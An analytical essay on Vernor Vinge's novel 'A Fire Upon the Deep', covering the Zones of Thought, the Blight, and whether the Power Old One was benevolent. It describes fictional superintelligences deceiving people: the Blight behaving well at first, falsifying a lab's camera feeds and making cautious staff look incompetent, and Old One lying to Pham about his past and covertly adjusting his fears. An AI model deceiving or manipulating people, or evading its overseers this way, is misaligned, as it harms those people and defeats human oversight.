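# Old One and the Countermeasure in Vernor Vinge's A Fire Upon the Deep

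## The novel, its galaxy and the Blight

*A Fire Upon the Deep* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Vernor Vinge. Tor Books published it in April 1992, and in 1993 it shared the Hugo Award for Best Novel, one of the genre's main prizes, with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*. The plot centers on a hostile superintelligence, the Blight, and a device, the Countermeasure, that stops it but does enormous damage. The man who sets off the device can do so because a second superintelligence, Old One, rebuilt him and left part of itself in his head. The story raises the broader questions of whether anyone can safely set one superintelligence against another, and when it is reasonable to trust a powerful ally one cannot understand.

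### The Zones of Thought

The plot depends on an invented physics in which location in the Milky Way limits how intelligent a mind or machine can be. The galaxy has four regions, called the Zones of Thought. A reference summary from EBSCO compares them to nested shells shaped roughly like a child's toy top. In chapter 8, a character explains that the Zones broadly follow the distribution of the galaxy's mass. The limits on intelligence loosen from the crowded centre to the thin outer edge.

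The Unthinking Depths lie around the galactic core, and hardly any intelligence, living or mechanical, is possible there. Pham Nuwen, a trader from the next region out, has been to their edge. In chapter 7 he describes a fleet of twenty ships that flew inward for a thousand years because its captain expected to find advanced civilizations near the core. After about 250 light-years, the ships began to drop out of contact one by one, sometimes with signs of computer failure or gross incompetence. Pham's own crew reached a barely habitable planet, "staggering around at about IQ 60", and probably killed themselves by fooling with the life support. Nobody aboard connected these failures with the region they were entering.

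The Slow Zone, or the Slowness, lies outside the Depths and contains Earth. People there can think normally, but nothing travels faster than light and nobody can build a true artificial intelligence. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on Vinge's later prequel *A Deepness in the Sky*, adds real nanotechnology to the list of impossibilities. It also points out that the inhabitants have no way of noticing that these limits are local, because they take the Slow Zone for the whole universe. The best starship they can build is a ramscoop, which gathers its fuel from space as it flies. Pham's trading fleet, the Qeng Ho, reaches almost a third of the speed of light this way, and its crews spend decades frozen between ports.

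The Beyond comes next. Here ships and messages travel faster than light, machines can match a human mind, and a communications network called the Known Net links hundreds of millions of worlds. The characters speak of the core as down and the rim as up, and conditions improve steadily with height. A starship covers about one light-year a day in the lowest part, the Bottom, while twenty light-years an hour is ordinary in the Middle Beyond. Machinery from higher up works less well the lower it goes, though some products of the top, such as antigravity fabric, still work far below where anyone could make them. Height improves what people can build but does little for human brains. Ravna Bergsndot, the novel's main human character, reflects in chapter 7 that the people of the Beyond and the "primitives" of the Slowness have the same possible intelligence.

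The Transcend, the outermost zone, includes the ends of the spiral arms, intergalactic space and most of what lies more than forty thousand light-years from the galactic centre. It is the only zone where anyone can build a truly superhuman mind.

The borders between the Zones move. The upper surface of the Slow Zone is hard to detect from a distance and harder to map, and it shifts over short periods, so a ship working near the Bottom may find itself a light-year or two inside the Slow Zone with a useless stardrive. Ships that work there therefore carry a ramscoop and coldsleep boxes, so that the crew can lie frozen and still get home, though they might be hopelessly out of date when they arrive (chapter 16). Shifts of this size are a known hazard, but the novel's ending depends on a vastly larger one.

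The characters do not know why the galaxy has Zones. *A Finite Future* assumes that superhuman beings partitioned it on purpose and leaves only their motive open, but no one in the novel can claim to know that much. In chapter 8, Ravna calls the Zones a natural protection, without which human-like minds would probably not exist. She compares the galaxy to an ocean in which people live in the abyss and the beings at the surface, though superior, cannot effectively reach them. She adds that those beings do fish, and that they sometimes poison the upper levels.

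### Powers, Perversions and the Blight

The Powers are the superintelligences of the Transcend. Races in the upper Beyond keep moving outward to where better machines work, and some of them become Powers, while others become the Powers' prey. Beings below the Transcend mostly can't understand what a Power wants, and the Beyond has an academic discipline, Applied Theology, that studies the question. Ravna compares the way Powers treat people to the way humans treat animals, which can be ingenious, sadistic, charitable or genocidal, and says that each of these has a million elaborations in the Transcend. Few Powers stay in communication for more than five or ten years, and nobody in the Beyond knows whether those that go silent die, lose interest or grow into something else. Ravna guesses that superhuman minds change too fast to remain what they were.

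A Perversion is a Power that turns on lesser civilizations and does them great harm. Amy Harlib's review of the novel in Strange Horizons includes malign intent in the definition, while Ravna defines a Perversion by its conduct, as a Power that victimizes the thinking beings of the Beyond. Perversions are rare by either definition. Ravna thinks most Powers have better uses for their time than "exterminating cockroaches in the wild".

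In chapter 8 the characters discuss how a Perversion comes into being. The Beyond has tens of thousands of archives, the major ones going back millions of years, and they include recipes for machines that work only in the Transcend. Blueshell, an alien trader, tells Pham that nobody can properly examine such a recipe lower down, and that once it runs in the Transcend, on the hardware it describes, it can itself become a thinking thing. Pham objects that careful people could stop at the first deviation from the plan. Ravna answers that a malign design would behave well at first, then leak into the laboratory's own network and falsify what the staff saw there. It would make the cautious staff look incompetent and invent emergencies that seemed to require stronger machines with fewer safeguards.

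She is reconstructing an accident from a hundred similar cases, and she gets close to what Vinge (1992) has already shown in the prologue. A party of archaeologist-programmers from Straumli Realm, a human civilization in the High Beyond, settles with its families on a dead planet just inside the Transcend, above an archive that has been off the networks for perhaps five billion years. They call the place the High Lab. They mean to skim the contents and leave, and they follow the archive's recipes for a faster local network because each step seems safe. One of the archive's early suggestions, presented as a safety precaution, isolates them by cutting off their resupply flights. By the time a few of them suspect anything, the thing in the network is falsifying every camera feed and every message from home.

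The Blight wakes there, and it has been alive before. The prologue follows the newborn's own thoughts, which are strong evidence for this. It expects to regain a dominion that it held five billion years earlier, and it reflects that it "had lived once before, then been reduced to nothing". It senses that something is missing from the archive's recipes and suspects that the missing piece is whatever destroyed it. Much later, on the Known Net, an intelligence company named Sandor proposes a similar history, in which a defence defeated an earlier Blight and a copy of each survived in a ruin that nobody visited. Sandor labels this as speculation, but it is worth taking seriously because it agrees with the prologue.

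The Blight takes over minds, living and artificial. Blueshell saw this happen on Straum without understanding it. Certain officials changed overnight and began to move like badly calibrated machinery, as if they were someone's fingers. Harlib says the Blight has enslaved every natural and artificial intelligence on thousands of worlds. John Clute, in his introduction to the 2020 edition, writes of "whole populations husked into obscene puppets". The Blight also loots archives and kills other Powers, at least three of them by Sandor's count.

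Sandor nevertheless thinks the destruction is the lesser part of the threat. The records contain Perversions almost as strong, but the Blight, unlike them, does not change. Other Powers burn out or wander off, so a civilization can hope to outlast a bad one. Sandor finds no sign of internal evolution in the Blight, calls it "less than a Power" in this respect, and fears that it will permanently be the only thinking thing in the High Beyond. Most of the Beyond had been counting on it to follow the usual pattern. In chapter 16 the Net reports that the Blight has stopped growing, and Blueshell jokes that it is settling into middle age. The attack that kills Old One comes the same evening.

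### The plot

The story begins with the High Lab's attempt to escape. The humans who suspect the truth load their children into coldsleep boxes and flee in two ships, an armed frigate and a clumsy container vessel. The Blight destroys the frigate, believing that it carries the one dangerous item from the archive, and hardly notices the other ship go. That second ship, with the Countermeasure aboard, runs all the way to the Bottom of the Beyond and lands on a planet whose inhabitants, the Tines, are at a roughly medieval level of technology. Tines resemble dogs, and a single one is no cleverer than a dog; four or more together form one person. A faction of them kills the two adults, Arne and Sjana Olsndot. Their son Jefri, who is eight, ends up with that faction and its leader Steel, while his fourteen-year-old sister Johanna reaches the rival kingdom of a ruler named Woodcarver. (Harlib puts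 this planet in the Slowness. It sinks there only at the end, and until then a rescue ship can reach it faster than light.)

Meanwhile, news of a new Perversion brings much more business to Relay, a communications and archive centre high above the plane of the galaxy. Ravna Bergsndot works there as the only human employee of its owner, the Vrinimi Organization. Old One, a customer in the Transcend, is buying up Vrinimi's capacity to learn about the Blight. It also wants a human, Pham Nuwen, who was found frozen in the wreck of his ship and revived with gaps in his memory. Ravna and Pham then meet the traders Blueshell and his mate Greenstalk, who have heard that a ship escaped the High Lab with part of the Perversion's recipe. The two traders are Skroderiders, beings like small ornamental trees that rely on six-wheeled carts for mobility and short-term memory. Relay finds the ship's signal,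 and Ravna begins to exchange messages with Jefri. Before a rescue can leave, the Blight destroys Relay and kills Old One, which forces part of its mind and knowledge into Pham as it dies. The characters call this remnant godshatter. Ravna and Pham escape with the Skroderiders in the traders' ship, the *Out of Band II*.

The voyage to the Tines' world takes up much of the rest of the book. A shift in the Zone boundary traps the ship in the Slowness for a time. Fanatics who blame humans for the Blight wreck Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home civilization. The crew discovers that the Blight can subvert any Skroderider, and Pham stops trusting his two Skroderider companions. Three fleets, including the Blight's, pursue the ship. Survivors from Sjandra Kei sacrifice their ships to delay the pursuit, and the Blight's fleet loses every vessel with a ramscoop in the process. On the planet, the crew sides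 with Woodcarver against Steel, and Blueshell dies rescuing Jefri. Pham, guided by the godshatter, joins with the Countermeasure and activates it. The Slow Zone surges outward over the Blight and a great many innocent civilizations. The Blight's fleet is left thirty light-years from the planet, about a thousand years' travel away. Pham dies, and Ravna and the children are marooned among the Tines.

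### Vinge's working notes

Since 1979, Vinge had typed comments to himself into his manuscripts, on lines marked so that they would not print. By his account in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, these comments made up about a fourth of the novel's manuscript. In April 1993, Brad Templeton of ClariNet, an electronic publisher, suggested releasing them. The annotated novel came out that year on a CD-ROM of award nominees, with the notes available beside the passages they concern.

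Vinge's introduction warns against using his notes as evidence on anything the story leaves unclear. He calls them "cryptic, repetitive, and inconsistent", says that nobody has rechecked the arithmetic, and adds that later books in the series may contradict them. Many discuss problems that he later solved but don't give the solutions. Some contain cut passages. Others come from friends who read drafts, and these usually carry the reader's initials. In the rest, "I" and "you" both tend to mean Vinge. Not every note records what he thought while writing, because in 1993 he revised them to make them more intelligible and added some background.

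In the first draft, Ravna was a secret agent, and Straumli Realm was an empire that unleashed the Blight in a desperate effort to avoid losing a war. Vinge abandoned that version after writing as far as the fall of Relay, but traces of it remain in the notes. A reader could mistake a remark there about "the war version" for a hidden fact about the Straumers, who commit no such crime in the finished book.

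Vinge's tags help somewhat. NO marks a suggestion he did not follow, INCON a possible inconsistency, and FRAG a loose piece of text that may contradict the final story. In one such fragment, at chapter 41, Johanna prepares a coldsleep box for Pham's body, which might allow him to be revived; in the published chapter he cannot be. A note at chapter 7 is harder to judge. In it, Vinge flags as highly important the idea that a machine of human intelligence ought to be able to run in the Slow Zone, even if no civilization there could live long enough to build one from scratch. In June 1991 he added that he was not sure how serious this was. The finished novel keeps the simpler rule that such a machine cannot run there. Where a note and the novel disagree, the novel determines what is true in the story, but this note is still good evidence that Vinge saw a difficulty.

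## What Old One did

### A customer in the Transcend

Old One first appears as a troublesome customer. In chapter 7, Ravna asks her boss, Grondr, which Power has been doing so much business with Relay, and whether it could be the Straumli Perversion. Grondr says no, unless it has fooled all the other Powers too. Vrinimi's marketing staff jokingly call it Old One because they have dealt with it for eleven years, a long time for a Power. Grondr classes it as a variant of the "Type 73 pattern", which he says is "rarely malicious", and adds that Vrinimi knows whom it grew out of.

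This reassurance is hard to judge because the novel never sets out the system of types. In a note on the chapter, Vinge reminds himself to invent one and put Old One in it. Ravna's main fear is that Old One will buy Pham and spread his mind across a vast number of simulations of human nature, which a Power could do without wishing him any harm.

Vrinimi sells message relay and access to its archive, and Old One is buying enormous amounts of both. For twenty days it takes a growing share of Relay's bandwidth, reaching almost five percent of the total on the worst afternoon. Most people who want bulk data from the archive send a ship, because links on the Known Net are slow. Old One refuses to, even for data it doesn't urgently need. Over the last hundred hours remote use of the archive has overtaken local use, and ninety percent of the remote use comes from Old One's account. Old One also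 sends almost as much data down to Relay as it takes out. Ravna finds this weird, but neither she nor Grondr explains it.

Old One pays Vrinimi very well, but Grondr is unhappy with the arrangement. Old One can outbid anyone in the Middle Beyond, and it is crowding out customers whom Vrinimi expects to need long after Old One has gone. Grondr tells Ravna that Vrinimi can't tolerate the situation for more than a few days.

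The congestion gets much worse that same night. Chapter 8 closes with a message on the Known Net from Windsong, Relay's chief competitor. Windsong counts 9,834 congestion complaints in five hundred hours, each involving services to tens of thousands of planets. Then, at twenty-seven seconds past midnight, Vrinimi began taking its backbone transceivers, which are swarms of antennas scattered over several light-years, out of general service. By 03:12 Old One had four of them besides the one it was already using, and its share of Relay's capacity had risen from at most five percent to over sixty. Vrinimi restored the four within hours and promised to pass on the extra payment to everyone it had cut off. Windsong was looking for backers for five new transceivers of its own, so it had a reason to dwell on the harm, but Grondr had said much the same to Ravna in private.

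### The making of Pham Nuwen

Vrinimi believes that it has revived a trader from the Slow Zone. The gaps in his memory seem to fit, because according to chapter 7 he froze by accident after a violent death, and accidental freezing damages the chemistry that stores memory. He remembers being the youngest son of a king on Canberra, a colony world that had sunk back to swords and castles. At thirteen he left with the Qeng Ho traders as a hostage, and he went on to win and lose command of groups of starships. He has already gone from medieval prince to star traveller, and then to the Beyond. He sees the Transcend as one more step, so he is delighted that a Power wants to buy him.

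In a note on the chapter, Vinge asks why a Power should take an interest in Pham when Sjandra Kei, a whole human civilization, is no more than three weeks' flight away. He answers that Pham is a setup.

The trap closes on the evening described in chapter 8, when Ravna shows Pham around the Docks, Relay's port. They reach a traders' bar, The Wandering Company, just after midnight, as the first transceiver goes out of service. Pham has been cocky and irritating all afternoon, but now he is tactful and attentive, and when a hostile alien throws a drink at the table, he catches it before Ravna fully realizes what is happening. He asks the Skroderiders a beginner's question about how careful researchers could have failed so badly, which prompts Blueshell's long explanation of archives and Perversions. Soon afterwards Blueshell lets slip the secret of the refugee ship. Ravna and Pham leave after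 half past two. The other three transceivers go out of service between 02:50 and 03:12, by which time the two are at her apartment, becoming lovers.

In chapter 9, according to SuperSummary's study guide *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Grondr tells Ravna that she has been with Old One. He explains that Old One altered Vrinimi's records of a recovered shipwreck and tampered with the remains. It then invented a set of memories by extrapolating from human archives and built Pham as an "Emissary Device", a human body that it can control completely when it has enough bandwidth. Ravna is furious and frightened, but also secretly triumphant, because nobody from her home world has ever spent eight hours with a Power.

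Old One seems to have been listening when the Skroderiders told their secret, though no character says so. Vinge's notes support this interpretation. Beside the conversation in the bar, he notes the irony that Pham serves as a foil both for "VSV" (his own initials) and for Old One, "for almost the same purpose". On this reading, Old One needed an ignorant character so that others would explain things to it, much as an author needs one so that others will explain things to the reader. Vinge also worries that Pham's change of character might jar "even though it is explained later", and jokes, next to Windsong's complaint, about the biggest "Peep" of all time. The novel doesn't show how much of Pham's conduct that night was his own.

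If this reading is right, Old One's later refusal looks worse, because it had already heard about the refugee ship from the people who knew most about it, when nobody with influence at Vrinimi took them seriously. Ravna doesn't know that Old One has probably just heard the two traders' answer about the Perversion. That evening she thinks it ironic that Old One and hundreds of other rich customers are jamming Relay with questions while the traders can't get a hearing.

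### The refusal

Pham stays at Relay after this as Old One's agent, and Ravna has to deal with the Power through him. Once Relay has found the refugee ship and she is in touch with Jefri, she wants Old One's help with the rescue, but it refuses. Chapter 16 recounts in retrospect how Ravna lost her temper and took it out on Pham. She later thinks this was wrong, since he was a target only because "his principal was beyond reach". Pham avoids her for weeks. Vrinimi thoroughly refits the *Out of Band II*, but the ship gets no improvements from the Transcend.

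Old One says through Pham that it thinks there are natural limits to how far something like the Blight will extend its interests. This is conventional wisdom in the Beyond, and the Blight's pause in chapter 16 seems to support it. Vrinimi's strategists don't believe that the secret aboard the refugee ship could hurt the Blight. They approve of the rescue because they hope to make money from whatever the ship is carrying.

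So Old One made a common mistake. It is unclear whether the lull was a real sign of weakness. In June 1991 Vinge noted that he was not clear himself why the Blight had slowed down, "unless it had something to do with its planning an attack on Old One". One of his readers suggested telling the audience that the slowdown was false. The finished chapter doesn't explain it, but the attack comes so soon afterwards that it is natural to guess the Blight was preparing for it.

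### The beach at Relay

A week before the rescue ship is due to leave, Ravna and the Skroderiders hold a small party on the artificial beach at the Docks. Pham walks up in the dark and says he owes her an apology. She assumes he means the quarrel and apologizes in return. He answers that hers was the lesser error, and that he is still trying to work out where he went wrong but doesn't think he has time. His stare is glassy, and Ravna guesses that Old One is abandoning him.

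He then asks her, as the expert, whether Powers have wars. She says there are rumours of conflict too subtle to call war. He tells her she is more or less right, and gives two reasons why he had not taken the Perversion seriously. Powers normally gain so much from cooperating, and he held this one in contempt as "a wimpy cur that fouls its own den", which he thought could not kill another Power in a billion years.

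Blueshell, whose memory for recent events is poor, asks who this is. The question makes Ravna look at her dataset, a small wrist computer, and she sees that a single customer has seized three transceivers. She is talking to Old One, which apologizes for its lack of charm. It says it is running on Pham's instincts and is "too busy trying to stay alive" to do better. Pham is drooling and can hardly stand. Ravna demands to know what Old One is doing to him, and it says it is making room.

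Old One describes the attack in fragments while Vrinimi, which doesn't believe its warnings, tries to force it off the transceivers. Old One now sees that the assault on Relay is a diversion from the attack on Old One itself, thousands of light-years away in the Transcend. The experts were wrong to agree that the Straumers had made a Class Two perversion. The attacker is very old and very big and is eating Old One alive, but Old One can only guess at what it is.

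In its apology, Old One tells Ravna that helping her earlier probably wouldn't have saved it, so it isn't admitting that its refusal caused its death. It says that helping her now will be "a measure of", breaks off, and starts again with "vengeance is a motive you would understand". It doesn't quite say that it wants revenge, and it may be picking the nearest human word for something else. Whether its help shows goodwill depends partly on how one reads that broken sentence.

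Old One has taken control of the *Out of Band II*, four thousand kilometres out, and is bringing it in. It warns Ravna to move fast and not to use agrav, the antigravity machinery that the Docks and most personal flight at Relay depend on. Over several weeks the Blight has drifted a few grams of self-copying matter into Relay, which is timed to break out now and will destroy all the advanced automation. If she doesn't board the ship within a thousand seconds, about seventeen minutes, she will die. If she lives, she must go to the Bottom and "Get the....", but Old One doesn't finish the sentence. Pham's body straightens and smiles, and Old One announces its gift to her, the best help it has left to give. The smile turns into wonder and then terror. Pham screams once and collapses.

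Everything that Ravna can check turns out to be true. Grondr's office reports that Old One has taken over most of Relay and is claiming there is an attack, and moments later the office detects an enemy fleet. As the Docks begin to fall, people around her take to the air, but Ravna remembers the warning and tells the Skroderiders to make for higher ground. Blueshell tries to fly anyway, but his agrav fails and the wind slams him down. Hundreds of fliers die. The ship that Old One called reaches them in time.

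The seizure of the transceivers may also have harmed Relay, because Vrinimi's staff were fighting Old One when they needed to watch for threats from outside. It probably made little difference to the outcome. The growth had been in place for weeks, and Grondr says Vrinimi would have been stronger than the attacking fleet if it had not been rotting from inside.

When Ravna reaches Pham, he has no pulse. Under his shirt she feels cavities where there should be flesh, and something foul drips from them. In a note on the passage, Vinge presumes that this was the receiving equipment through which Old One controlled him, and asks why Vrinimi had never noticed it. After the four of them escape, the ship's surgeon saves him.

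What Old One leaves in Pham goes on to defeat the Blight, which suggests that it really was Old One speaking through him. Vinge expected that some readers might suspect the Blight had been speaking through Pham all along, to send the ship where it wanted. In one note he asks how to "defuse reader speculation" that the dying Old One was an impostor, and adds in brackets that he wants it to be real. In another he looks for a way to convince the characters.

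### What remained in Pham

Pham carries the godshatter for the rest of the novel, and it uses him. During the pursuit he spends hours staring at the tracking display or going through the ship's library and the news faster than anyone could consciously read. He tells Ravna that the godshatter is working out who owns each ship behind them and what it can do. He doesn't know the details, because his self-awareness is "on vacation" while the programs run. He insists that this is different from what the Blight does to Skroderiders and that he still has charge of his own soul. Ravna notices that he smiles as he says it, as if he knew how little the assurance proves, and the smile convinces her more than the words do that he is still there.

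One result of this study is that Pham gives advice whose purpose nobody else can see. When the survivors of Sjandra Kei attack the Blight's fleet, he has them target the ships with ramscoops. Ravna understands the reason only in chapter 41, when the returning Slow Zone is about to strand the remaining ships, which would have needed ramscoops to continue.

By then the godshatter has almost displaced Pham. Ravna finds him sitting inside the refugee ship with half his hair burned away, his arms shaking, muttering in a language she doesn't know. The Countermeasure has grown out of the ship's walls and deep into his chest, and he isn't resisting. Pilgrim, the Tinish pack watching over him, describes the state as "all the normal personality traded for computation". At times Pham surfaces and his voice turns nearly normal, then his face goes blank again. At one point he says that "we", then "I",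 then "it" moved the Zone boundary. The device had been trying to act without coordination, which caused the disturbances in the Zones during the voyage. The godshatter supplies the control it lacked, and Pham is now guiding the device.

Old One neither built the Countermeasure nor ever had it, though it sends Ravna to fetch something and its remnant operates the device she finds. The High Lab refugees carried the device out of the archive. In chapter 41 Pham says that "something beyond the Powers" designed it and that Old One had only guessed at such beings. We can't know how good the guess was, because Old One's instruction on the beach breaks off before naming what Ravna should fetch. A few hours after leaving Relay, Ravna tells the Skroderiders that Old One thought the refugee ship held something that could harm a Power among Powers, which seems a fair summary of what it had conveyed.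 Old One is still learning even as a remnant. Pham reports that its ghost is amused, and that seeing beyond the Powers was "almost worth dying for".

### Pham's memories

When the Slow Zone rushes back over the planet, neither the godshatter nor the Countermeasure merged with Pham's body can keep running. In these last moments, told from Pham's point of view, he thinks of himself as a tool that someone made and used and is about to discard, "a man who never was". Old One's ghost lasts a little longer than the device, and for once it doesn't push him aside. It touches his mind gently, as a person might pet a loyal dog, then corrects the comparison, calling him a brave wolf.

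It also tells him the truth about where he came from. It did build him from several bodies in the junkyard near Relay, so Grondr was right about that. But only one of those bodies had a mind and a set of memories that it could revive, and they are Pham's own. His childhood on Canberra, his centuries with the Qeng Ho and the last voyage all happened. In chapter 7 he could describe his last ship only as the "wild witless bird", and now he has its real name, the *Wild Goose*. (Pham is also a central character in Vinge's prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, which leaves no doubt that he existed.)

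The ghost explains that it deceived Pham because he was so strong that it could never control him "without first casting you into doubt". Vinge doesn't explain how the doubt worked. A plausible interpretation is that Pham could have drawn on his own past to resist the voice in his head, but had no obvious reason to refuse it once he believed it had invented him. This would have been an efficient method, since Old One did not have to damage the mind it wanted to use. Pham believed the lie throughout the voyage, even though Old One was dead and could no longer give him orders from the Transcend.

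The novel leaves open why the truth comes out at this point. The barriers in Pham's mind give way through "the final failing of Old One's control, or His final gift", and Pham decides that it doesn't matter which. Vinge's planning notes lean towards the gift. They propose that the godshatter had withheld the truth as part of the way it controlled Pham (he adds "mumble mumble hand-waving") and now reveals it "as a last kindness". The published chapter is more guarded, and its reading is better supported. The ghost clearly speaks to Pham and is gentle with him, but it also no longer needs the lie and may no longer have the strength to keep it up.

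Ravna has loved Pham without believing in his past, and he reaches towards her to tell her that he is real. But the Slowness closes over him first, and when the lights come on she sees only his body, tangled in something that looks like rotted wood.

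## Whether Old One was benevolent

The ghost is gentle with Pham in his last moments, which could suggest that Old One was a benevolent Power. Benevolence means caring about someone else's good for that person's own sake. People often use the word more loosely, for a helper who means them no harm, shares their enemy, or happens to do them good. A superintelligence could be any of these without caring about anyone.

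### Goodwill and the things that resemble it

Goodwill means wanting someone to be well, whoever brings it about. A neighbour who sits up all night with a sick child out of goodwill would be just as glad if someone else had cured the child that afternoon, whereas a person who wanted the fee or the credit would be disappointed. Goodwill is more than an absence of malice. A driver who soaks a pedestrian by going through a puddle didn't want anyone to get wet, but he didn't slow down either. People can also help each other only because they have a shared enemy. Two rival shopkeepers may split the cost of a night watchman, but once the police catch the local burglar, neither has a reason to protect the other. An action can also have a good effect that nobody intended, as when a burglar knocks over a lamp and wakes a family whose kitchen is already on fire.

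Shared interest and goodwill can occur together. Two shopkeepers who hire a watchman together may also like each other, but hiring him isn't evidence that they do, because they would have hired him anyway. The best evidence of goodwill is therefore help that serves no other purpose, and the best evidence against it is a failure to help when helping would have been easy. Whether the help turns out well proves little either way, since a devoted nurse can give the wrong medicine.

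| What Old One did | Goodwill | Absence of malice | Shared enemy | Good effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traded with Relay | No sign of it | Probably | Old One did not yet take the Blight seriously | A fortune for Vrinimi, disruption for its other customers |
| Refused to help the rescue | Evidence against | Yes | Yes, but Old One didn't see it | None |
| Apologized to Ravna | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Ravna learned what was happening |
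| Gave her the warning, the ship and the godshatter | Possible, but the fight explains all three | Yes | Yes | Saved Ravna and made the Blight's defeat possible, at great cost to Pham and others |
| Deceived Pham about his past | Evidence against | Probably | The lie served the fight | Kept Pham usable, but made him miserable |
| Was gentle as he died | The best evidence for | Yes | No longer relevant | A few seconds of comfort |

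Old One's lack of malice is easy to grant, since it never seems to want anyone to suffer, even when it does serious damage. According to SuperSummary, Grondr tells Ravna in chapter 9 that Old One nearly destroyed the Organization by diverting Relay's resources, and that the Organization has now restricted Old One to a single transceiver. In a note at chapter 7, one of Vinge's readers suggested that Vrinimi could take its payment in improvements to Relay that would relieve the load, and Vinge wrote that the suggestion was apt. In the published chapter, Grondr says that Old One could offer nothing that would last. He may be right, but Old One doesn't seem to have looked for a remedy.

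### The case for benevolence

The case for benevolence rests on what Old One does when it has almost nothing left. While fighting for its life on the beach, it uses some of its attention to warn Ravna and bring her a ship. It warns Vrinimi too, though Vrinimi doesn't believe it. It doesn't expect to survive, so it can't hope to benefit. It also apologizes to Ravna, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it only wanted a courier.

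The broken sentence about vengeance fits this view. Old One probably wouldn't have begun with something else if revenge were its only motive.

A defender of Old One can argue that it refused to help because it was mistaken about the Blight. A kind person with false beliefs will often fail to help, and Old One changed course as soon as it learned the truth.

The strongest evidence of Old One's benevolence is that the ghost tells Pham the truth about his memories after the Countermeasure has done its work, when the truth can't make him more useful. No motive except benevolence explains this well, unless the ghost didn't choose to tell him and Old One's control was simply failing. Plenty of people love their dogs for the dogs' sake, so the comparison with petting a dog doesn't rule out benevolence, though it sounds condescending. The ghost also calls Pham a wolf, an animal that nobody owns.

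It is less clear that the ghost's feelings were Old One's. In chapter 33 Pham describes the godshatter as "a very narrow thing" that is not alive and may not even be very smart. If he is right, one possible interpretation is that the dying Old One put this last kindness into the godshatter in advance. That would be impressive, because Old One had very little time and had to fit everything it left behind into Pham's head.

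### The case against

Old One's mistake about the Blight explains why it saw no need to fight, but not why it left Jefri where he was. In the weeks after the refusal, Jefri wrote to Ravna that he didn't feel good a lot and that "the bad packs will be back". He would have needed rescuing even if the Blight had never moved again. Old One was rich enough to crowd whole civilizations out of Relay, so it could surely have spared something for the rescue ship. This is the clearest case of Old One withholding help it could easily have given, and it did so when it had no troubles of its own.

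The apology is also odd, because Old One judges its refusal by whether helping Ravna would have saved Old One itself. It doesn't mention Jefri, the other children or the people the Blight has already taken.

Everything Old One does for Ravna on the beach would also make sense if it needed someone to carry a weapon to the Bottom. She would have to survive, have the ship, and travel with the godshatter. Vinge never shows Old One giving the crowds at the Docks the same warning about agrav, although by then it controls most of Relay. Old One may have tried to warn them (the local network was failing, and nobody believed it), so this isn't proof of indifference, but the only warning we see goes to Ravna, who has a job to do.

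Nobody asks Pham whether he wants to be given to Ravna. When she finds him without a pulse, she thinks of him bitterly as "Old One's gift to her" and damns all the Powers.

The lie about Pham's past keeps hurting him long after Old One is dead. In chapter 33 he tells Ravna that all he has to rely on is the godshatter and memories that "may be the biggest fakes of all". He has also become so suspicious of Blueshell that he locks him out of the ship's systems and writes his own security programs. These programs help set off a string of failures, including a fire that destroys most of the workshop and the loss of half the ship's water.

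Pham insists that the godshatter isn't causing his suspicion. But after the fire Vinge, narrating from Ravna's point of view, writes that the godshatter had relied too heavily on Pham doing everything himself and was now "turning down the paranoia a little". In May 1991 Vinge reminded himself to make it clearer that the paranoia "is unnatural". So Old One's godshatter was probably adjusting Pham's fear while he believed the fear was his own. Goodwill could perhaps justify this if the fate of the Beyond depended on it, but it is very different from caring about Pham for his own sake.

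The line about Pham being a tool to be discarded is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is Pham's own thought, and he has it while he still believes his past is fake. He is right, though, that Old One used him. The evidence for vengeance goes a little beyond Old One's one remark. When the surge comes, Vinge writes that Old One has been avenged, along with Jefri's parents and the Straumers.

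Old One was probably not consistently benevolent. It meant no harm, and from the night of the attack it shared an enemy with Ravna. Any goodwill it had shows clearly only at the end, and only towards Pham. That goodwill may well have been real, but it is not good evidence that Old One cared about Ravna, the children or the Beyond.

### Motives in human terms

Vengeance may be the wrong word for Old One's motive, because Old One was speaking through Pham and relying on his instincts. Pham grew up in a court where his aunts and uncles schemed to murder him, and he later belonged to a fleet that relied partly on its reputation for retribution. Old One may have turned to the idea of vengeance because it was familiar to Pham. If so, the regret in the apology may also be Pham's.

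Ravna doubts that people can understand a Power's motives at all. In chapter 8 she asks Pham how long a fish would have to study to understand human motivation. She admits the analogy isn't good but calls it the only safe one. Vinge's notes at chapter 7 include a related idea, that Powers only seem capricious "because of our small interface with them".

A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a collection of exchanges about Vinge's ideas, is more hopeful, and argues that a lesser mind can predict some of what a greater one will do without coming close to understanding its thoughts. Lesser creatures already do this with humans. Their models capture the few aspects of our behaviour that matter to them, so they survive, often at our expense.

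Ravna can tell from Old One's last acts that it wants the Blight stopped, but not whether its motive is revenge, a duty to other Powers or something that has no human name. Goodwill is harder to detect than hostility to the Blight, since it would show most clearly if Old One's interests conflicted with hers. Once the two are on the same side, Old One doesn't live long enough for that to happen.

### Good's rule

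*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium held about a year after the novel came out, discusses the same problem outside fiction. The singularity is the point at which superhuman intelligence arrives and our models of the future stop working. When Vinge asks how bad life might be after that, he suggests that we "think of the different ways we relate to animals". Ravna makes the same comparison.

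Vinge finds some of the cruder physical abuses implausible. He worries more that larger minds would have uses for minds of about human ability as components. Some might only process signals. Others might be very human-like, but with a one-sided dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. Vinge doesn't mention the novel here, but the description is close to Pham in his trances, when "all Pham's mind was turned into a processor" for Old One's programs (chapter 33).

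The essay then turns to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who wrote in 1965 about machines that could far surpass any human intellect. Good had proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He calls it a wonderful, paradoxical idea, and says that most of his friends don't believe it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". (The wording may not be Good's. In his notes, Vinge asks for help finding the source, which he only remembers hearing about sometime in the 1960s.)

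The ordinary golden rule is partly practical, because if I treat my neighbour well, she may do the same for me. But an inferior usually can't return the favour on a scale that matters, and a superior who could reward me may not know or care how I treated someone else.

Good's rule applies to Old One because it is far above Ravna and Pham and below whatever made the Countermeasure. Old One presumably wouldn't want a higher being to use it as a component without asking, lie to it about its own past, or ignore a plea that the being could answer with almost no effort. Under the rule, it should therefore have told Pham the truth, asked him before filling his head, helped Jefri when Ravna first begged it to, and left some of Relay for everyone else. It told Pham the truth only when he was about to die, and it did none of the other things.

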